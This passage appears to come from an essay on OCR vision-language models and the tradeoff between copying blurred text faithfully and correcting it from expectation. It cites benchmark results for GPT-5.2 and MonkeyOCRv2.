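Under the scoring rule, greater fidelity should reduce accuracy mainly on blurred ordinary words, which hardly any of these experiments tested. OmniDocBench consists largely of legible documents, where a model could give its expectations much less weight and still read nearly everything. Wang and colleagues' results therefore show that training can improve fidelity without harming ordinary reading of clear pages, but they don't show whether the same is true of poor scans.

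SceneFaith suggests that greater fidelity can come with more garbled answers. GPT-5.2 copied 50.2% of blurred signs exactly when the scene was visible and 68.3% when Cheng and colleagues painted the scene grey. But answers that matched neither the printed text nor the usual spelling also rose, from 4.5% to 10.9%. Removing the context turned some corrections into faithful copies and others into garbled words. If the signs had been spelt normally, the scene would have helped the model avoid some of that garbling.

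The image reconstruction used to train MonkeyOCRv2 is a better sign that this tradeoff is avoidable, because it improved accuracy on both shuffled and ordinary text at low resolution. A sharper scan should improve both for any model. If the page itself is damaged and no better copy exists, the only way to avoid choosing between the two errors is to mark the word as uncertain.
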